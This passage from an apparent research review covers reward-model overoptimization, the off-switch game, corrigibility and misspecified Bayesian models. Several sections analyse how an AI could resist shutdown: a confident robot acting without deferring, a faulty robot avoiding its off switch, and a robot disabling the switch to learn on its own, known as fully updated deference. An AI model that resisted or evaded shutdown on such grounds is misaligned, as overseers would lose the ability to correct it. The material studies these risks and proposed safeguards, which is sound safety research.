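Unusualness also takes less memory and computation to measure than disagreement within an ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles require extra memory and computation even when their members are only adapters, and argues for an estimate that developers could add to any trained reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) offer such a method for best-of-N sampling.

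They start from a technique called curiosity, which encourages a reinforcement learning agent to explore. A small network learns to predict some features of the situations the agent meets, and the agent earns extra reward where the predictions are bad, because those situations are probably new. Yu and his co-authors turn the bonus into a penalty:

1. Sample answers to a set of questions from the policy. Nobody has to label them.
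2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features for those answers. The features come from the tenth layer of the reward model, which stays frozen.
3. For each new answer, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

The predictor does well on answers like those it trained on and badly on others. Running it takes about as much compute as running the reward model once more.

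The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training questions. They then tested it on new GSM8K questions, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at 512.

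| Benchmark | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the loss from 7.8 points to 1.5 and raised the peak. The result did not depend on a finely tuned penalty. In a separate run, accuracy at 512 was 76.0% when the penalty had 40% of the weight in the combined score, 80.2% at 60% and 81.0% at 80%.

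The column for the penalty alone shows results for a rule that ignores the reward and returns whichever answer looks most typical, and so makes no direct use of what people prefer. On GSM8K, this rule accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained at N = 512. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward made the results worse. Yu and colleagues think the reward model failed on problems much harder than those it was trained on, and favoured answers that looked like good reasoning but were wrong. The BIG-Bench Hard result is therefore strong evidence that the reward model was unreliable there, but weaker evidence for combining a reward with a penalty.

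Part of the gain also comes from formatting. The prompts included an instruction to end with the answer in a fixed format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without that ending first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer with the right ending rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easy questions most answers contain the right number, and the penalty helps by removing those in the wrong format. The 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard may have a similar cause, since many of its tasks are multiple-choice and guessing would score higher. Comparing the method with a simple filter for badly formatted answers would show how much more the penalty contributes.

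### Unfamiliar is not the same as uncertain

The predictor's error is not the spread of a posterior over reward functions, since it involves no probabilities for different rewards and developers train the predictor without human comparisons. A posterior narrows when people judge more answers, but there is no reason to expect the predictor's error to shrink as a result. The error does shrink if developers train the predictor on more answers that nobody has judged.

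In the paper's tests, a predictor with a larger network reproduced the features better, with an error of 0.127 instead of 0.242, but accuracy at N = 512 fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger network also predicted the features of unusual answers well, so the method penalised them less. The predictor therefore needs to be accurate, but not so accurate that it also reproduces the features of unusual answers. The choice of features matters too. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network, as in some curiosity methods, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

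Measuring unfamiliarity can catch errors that all the reward models share, which measuring disagreement would miss. In the length example, a predictor trained on answers of about 100 words would probably do badly on one of 400 words, even if every reward model agreed that the long answer was excellent. But if the reward model is wrong about typical answers, the predictor's error stays small and the penalty has no effect, so a policy whose ordinary answers are already too long would keep producing them.

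### Good answers that look unusual

Any such penalty can cause an answer to be rejected when it is unusual because it is better, just as the robot in Lavaland would have avoided a pot of gold. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score is so conservative that it can reduce performance. Yu and colleagues call an earlier method "overly conservative" too. That method limits how far the distribution of selected answers may move from the policy's usual one, and they object that it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

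They reply that penalising individual rewards still allows an unusual answer to be chosen if its reward is high enough. If a typical answer has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.2, its final score is 0.8, while an unusual answer with a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1.5 scores 1.5. This works only if the reward model gives the exceptional answer a high reward, and its scores are least reliable for unfamiliar answers.

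A theorem in the same paper depends on a related assumption. Yu and colleagues represent answers as points drawn from a normal distribution, where the true reward depends only on certain directions. The learned reward weights those directions correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If the spurious part of the reward varies as much as the true part, best-of-N obtains about 71% of the best possible true reward, however large N is. With a suitable penalty, the share approaches 100%. But the penalty applies only to directions assumed not to affect the true reward, so in this model it can never lower an answer's score for being unusually good.

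The better defence of pessimism is empirical. Most text that a policy rarely produces is bad, so penalising it is usually right. How often the penalty is wrong depends on the task. A mathematics problem usually has a correct solution in an ordinary form, and 512 attempts have a good chance of including one. A request for a poem or a new research idea may have no good answer that looks typical. The experiments above cover mathematics, reasoning, summaries and general instructions, but none measured how many original answers the penalty discarded.

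A different form of pessimism penalises answers that divide people. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the formula that Hahami and colleagues use for ensembles to the ratings that different people give, or might give, to the same answer. Suppose half of the raters give a joke 10 and the other half give it 0. The standard deviation of the ratings stays at 5, while the epistemic uncertainty about their average falls from 2.5 with four raters to 0.5 with a hundred. A penalty on that uncertainty therefore fades as raters are added, but a penalty on the spread of the ratings still favours a bland joke over a divisive one. Zou and colleagues intend this in order to avoid answers that some users would strongly dislike, but it also works against answers that a minority would value most.

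When the penalty reflects a lack of evidence, developers can avoid rejecting some good answers by asking people about the ones it rejects. The most useful answers to ask about have a high estimated reward and high uncertainty, since a label would show whether the policy had found a better answer or an error in the reward model. With an ensemble or a Laplace approximation, such labels lower the uncertainty about similar answers. The caution method has no equivalent step. Retraining its predictor on the policy's newer answers would remove the penalty from them whether or not they were good.

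## The off-switch game and the limits of a wrong model

A system can let a person decide whether a doubtful action goes ahead, instead of penalising the action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) worked out when a robot built to maximise a person's reward would do this. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent that maximises a fixed reward has a reason to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, puts it.

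### The game in numbers

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the switch. The person knows what the action is worth to them, while the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.2 on average. If the robot waits and the person never errs, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 on average. By waiting, the robot in effect gets an answer to a question about the reward, with no penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a person who never errs is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off,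 and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

This works only if the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning were as likely to trip the switch for a good action as for a bad one, the expected value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and being off, which cannot exceed the higher of the two.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting yields 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability p, acting yields 2p − 1 and waiting yields p − e. When p is above one half, waiting is better than acting only if e is below 1 − p, the robot's own estimate of the chance that acting is a mistake.

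| Belief that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting pays if the person errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |

The robot therefore defers less as it grows more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. People would sometimes want it to defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

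They also considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and whose choice between allowing the action and switching the robot off follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The next table applies their model to show how much a robot gains by waiting instead of acting when its belief about the action's value is normal with a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Person never errs | Person follows Bradley–Terry |
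| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

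### When the robot has information the person lacks

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code for the job. Only the person knows the computer's operating system version, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

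| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. A person with version 1.0 can then block whatever the assistant asks about without losing the +3 from legacy code, and the average rises to 1.75. This is the best the two can do together, and it requires the assistant to act sometimes without waiting, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant's only aim is to help.

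Garber and colleagues proved that when a person knows everything an assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to them at no loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person better information can make the best assistant defer less. An assistant that runs code without asking may therefore be acting in the person's interest, but an observer could not easily distinguish this from a fault.

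### How a posterior becomes certain of something false

In all these examples, the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose instead that raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, and that the system considers only two hypotheses. One predicts that they will choose A 70% of the time, and the other predicts 40%. Both are wrong. If the raters choose A in 120 out of 200 comparisons, the odds for the first hypothesis over the second grow by a factor of

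(0.7/0.4)¹²⁰ × (0.3/0.6)⁸⁰ ≈ 120,000.

A system that started with even odds is now almost certain of a false hypothesis. This figure is typical, but it varies greatly by chance. With 130 choices of A, the odds would be about 33 billion to 1 for the same hypothesis, and with 110 they would be about 2 to 1 for the other.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) examines such cases as the data grow without limit. The posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, whereas under a correct model it converges on the truth. In the example, the divergence is 0.023 nats per answer for the first hypothesis and 0.081 for the second. Multiplying the difference of about 0.0585 by 200 answers gives the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of the first.

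If two hypotheses are equally bad, the posterior may never settle. Suppose raters choose A half the time, while one hypothesis predicts 40% and the other 60%. The odds then swing back and forth at random, and after 200 answers there is about an even chance that the odds favour one hypothesis by more than 50 to 1.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very flexible models and derived how fast the posterior concentrates. It also showed that some wrong assumptions are harmless. For example, a model that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still learn the right curve from noisy measurements.

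The least bad hypothesis also depends on which questions the system chooses to ask. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best in the situations its own actions produce. In mini-golf, the learner with the linear model asked mostly about shots near the boundary, so it would settle on the weights that best explain answers about those shots.

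Suppose that a robot's action is worth +1 under the 70% hypothesis and −1 under the 40% one. After the 200 comparisons, the robot will wait for a person's decision only if that person errs less than once in 120,000 decisions. Yet the evidence is not a reliable guide to the action's value, because neither hypothesis is true. The lava example was different because the robot's uncertainty included lava's unknown weight.

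### A sign error that defeats the switch

A programming mistake can have the same effect. The off-switch game belongs to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework, in which a person knows the reward, a robot does not, and the robot tries to maximise it for the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky action's value and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of cases, however, a sign error in the robot's code turns the −50 into +54.

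The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or more no matter what it learns about the person, so it takes that action whatever its orders are. The code is faulty and the action harmful in 5% of cases, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average reward. Even with a person who gives perfect orders, the overall average is about −1. An off switch doesn't change this, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

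If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the average can rise to 0.9. The person always orders the safe action and switches the robot off if it does anything else. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the faulty version will do so. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive:

- A large reward for shutting down would make correctly programmed robots shut down too, so they would achieve nothing.
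- A reward equal to what the robot expected to earn by continuing makes it indifferent once it reaches the switch. But the robot still avoids the switch if doing so brings any small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

Carey accepts that the original theorems hold when the robot's prior and reward function are free of errors. He objects that people need an off switch precisely when other safeguards have failed. He argues for a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, so that the switch doesn't depend on every other part being correct.

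### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their game. The person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

In the earlier example, suppose the robot could study the person until its probability of misjudging the action fell to d. By the same arithmetic, this plan yields 0.6 − d, while waiting yields 0.6 − e, so studying is better when d is less than e. If the person errs 5% of the time and the robot would err 1% of the time, studying yields 0.59 and waiting yields 0.55.

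The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raised it as an objection to the work of Russell's group. Once a robot has learned everything it can, it has nothing more to gain from the person's decisions. It can't resolve any uncertainty that remains, so it averages over the possible reward functions and behaves as if it had a single fixed one. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it has finished learning. For the same reason, it would resist designers who wanted to replace its prior.

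Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is. This uncertainty gives it a reason to learn about colours, but not to listen to someone who objects to the paperclips.

Defenders reply that if the robot reasons correctly and its hypotheses include the true reward, it resists the switch only when being switched off would be worse by the person's own standards. In the example, the person gets 0.59 instead of 0.55. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write a prior that would lead a very capable system to the right reward, and that corrigibility was supposed to protect people if the prior was wrong.

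Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the true reward will be among the hypotheses and how soon the problem would arise. A robot that still has much to learn from people gains by listening to them, so its uncertainty may support deference for a long time before running out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes from the original result that deference depends on where else the robot can get information, as well as on calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

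### When the model of the person is wrong

Even if the true reward is among a robot's hypotheses, a wrong model of how people act can lead the robot away from it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses what a system would learn from unlimited observations of a person's behaviour, covering three standard models of that behaviour.

The simplest model, which assumes that the person always acts optimally, tolerates no misspecification. A Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely, tolerates much more. It leads to the right optimal policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it ranks all policies correctly only if it is wrong about nothing except how random the person is. The third model, maximal causal entropy, tolerates more misspecification than the first and less than the second.

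None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the rate at which a person gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose an assistant watches someone choose between a snack now, which it knows is worth 1, and a meal in three hours, which is really worth 2. The person gives a reward 70% of its weight for each hour of delay, so the meal counts as 2 × 0.7³ = 0.69, and they usually take the snack. The assistant assumes 95% instead. To explain the same choices, it concludes that the meal is worth 0.69/0.95³ = 0.80, and more observations will only make it more certain of this. When both are available immediately, it will serve the snack, although the person would much prefer the meal.

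A wrong model of how actions affect the world causes the same kind of failure. However, Skalse and Abate use a strict standard, counting a learned reward as wrong unless it has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to lead to similar policies, but they did not analyse that case.

Even with a correct model of the person, a robot may be unable to tell two goals apart. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal for two goals, observing it can leave the robot's belief in the true goal below 1 even when the person makes no mistakes. For example, the action may be the only best one for the true goal and one of three equally good ones for the other. If the robot starts with even odds, one observation raises its belief in the true goal to only 75%. The paper's remedy is for the person to choose actions that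 distinguish the goals, and for the robot to interpret them accordingly. Without that remedy, the robot's uncertainty still reflects the evidence, so it has a reason to listen to the person. A wrong discount rate is more dangerous because it leads the robot to a precise but false answer.

### Giving the robot more hypotheses

The obvious remedy is to consider more hypotheses. In the example with the raters, the true hypothesis is that they choose A 60% of the time. Suppose the system had given it a probability of 1% and split the rest evenly between the two false ones. After the 200 typical comparisons, the true hypothesis would be ahead by almost 2 to 1, and after 400 by about 170 to 1. Enough data can overcome a small prior probability, but a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there regardless of the data.

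In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of missing and unnecessary hypotheses. In their model, a person gives the robot an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward is a weighted sum of features, whose weights the robot learns from the orders. They proved that if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on its posterior mean does better on average than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient over time, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

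In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the right model, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

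Missing features cause the robot to disobey because it cannot explain some orders without them. As in the mini-golf example, a linear reward can never rate an option halfway between two others above both of them, so the robot has no reason to choose it. The person may have a good reason to order that option because of a missing feature, but the robot will treat the order as a mistake.

Maximum likelihood is cruder than Bayesian inference but less sensitive to a wrong assumption about how often people err. Changing that assumption only rescales the reward weights that a maximum-likelihood robot estimates, so the robot chooses the same actions. The change can alter the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean, because the assumption determines how much the person's orders count against the prior.

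No designer can include every possibility in the robot's model, though. Carey argues that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Any approximation used instead would also need to be free of serious errors.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A robot whose hypotheses don't include the true one might still detect this by checking the better hypothesis against the data. The odds between two hypotheses don't reveal the problem, because they measure only which one is better. If raters chose A 70% of the time, 200 comparisons would give about 140 choices of A, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The actual 120 is three standard deviations too low, which would happen about once in a thousand times. With only 20 comparisons, there would be about 12 choices of A instead of the expected 14,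 a difference easily explained by chance.

Milli and colleagues propose a check of this kind. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should obey almost any order if that order is its only evidence, because some set of weights will usually make the order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and tests whether each one, taken alone, would have led it to obey. If too many orders fail this test, the robot is probably missing features, and it stays obedient from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well otherwise.

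Carey shows that such a check can miss a deeper error. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always takes the good one, so the robot predicts the person's behaviour perfectly and passes the check. But when the robot acts for itself, it takes the bad one every time.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate how well its hypotheses explain what a person does. Their model is

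P(demonstration | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost under θ),

where θ is a set of weights on known features and β is again the person's reliability. Most methods fix β in advance. Here the robot learns β and θ together, and a low β for every θ is a warning that no hypothesis fits.

For example, suppose a person can choose among five movements, which cost 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 under some hypothesis. If the person picks the one that costs 0, that choice is about four times as likely with a β of 2 as with a β of 0, which amounts to random choice. If the person picks the one that costs 2, that choice is almost thirteen times as likely with a β of 0 as with a β of 2. If the choice fits a β of 0 better under every hypothesis, the estimate of β falls for all of them. At a β of 0, all hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the demonstration leaves the robot's beliefs about θ unchanged.

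Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. None of its features measured distance from the person, and when the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot's confidence was low under every hypothesis.

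The check failed when the person was in a different position. Some movements that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Only the demonstrations that passed close to the laptop showed that the available explanations were missing something. Agreement among those explanations did not mean that any of them was right, just as agreement among reward models can reflect a shared error.

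In a separate study, twelve people pushed a robot arm to correct it while it moved. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, such as the angle of the cup, a robot with a fixed β wrongly changed its other weights. The robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the right feature, the two methods performed equally well.

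Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature can look like slight noise. In the rater example, roughly halving β lowers the prediction from 70% to 60%, which fits the data perfectly. They expect this problem to grow as hypothesis spaces become more expressive, because a flexible model can explain almost any single demonstration. Wider hypothesis spaces therefore make misspecification less likely but harder to detect, since only a larger and more varied set of human inputs would reveal it.

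The robot's response to a misfit matters as much as detecting it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and continue its task. Ignoring an unexplained push may be sensible for a robot carrying a cup, but it would defeat the purpose of an off switch, since people are most likely to need the switch for reasons the robot doesn't understand. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an extreme version of this danger. An agent that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure might discard the ability to represent concepts such as consent or harm. It would then treat corrections that involve those concepts as noise.

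### Building in deference directly

Like Carey, some recent work does not rely on uncertainty about the reward to make a system accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to optimise a person's reward, and building such an AI is an unsolved problem. The paper gives a way to convert any goal into one under which the system accepts updates. The conversion covers obeying a request to shut down, but the original goal must still ensure that the system keeps people informed enough to make the request and that shutting down causes no harm.

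*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the game of Garber and colleagues, in which the robot may know things the person doesn't. It proves that a small set of designed reward functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted, one-step version of that game, then extends the approach to several steps. Part of the design checks whether the robot would end up off if it waited and the person pressed the switch. A designer would still have to specify that condition correctly, but it is much smaller than a prior over everything people might want.
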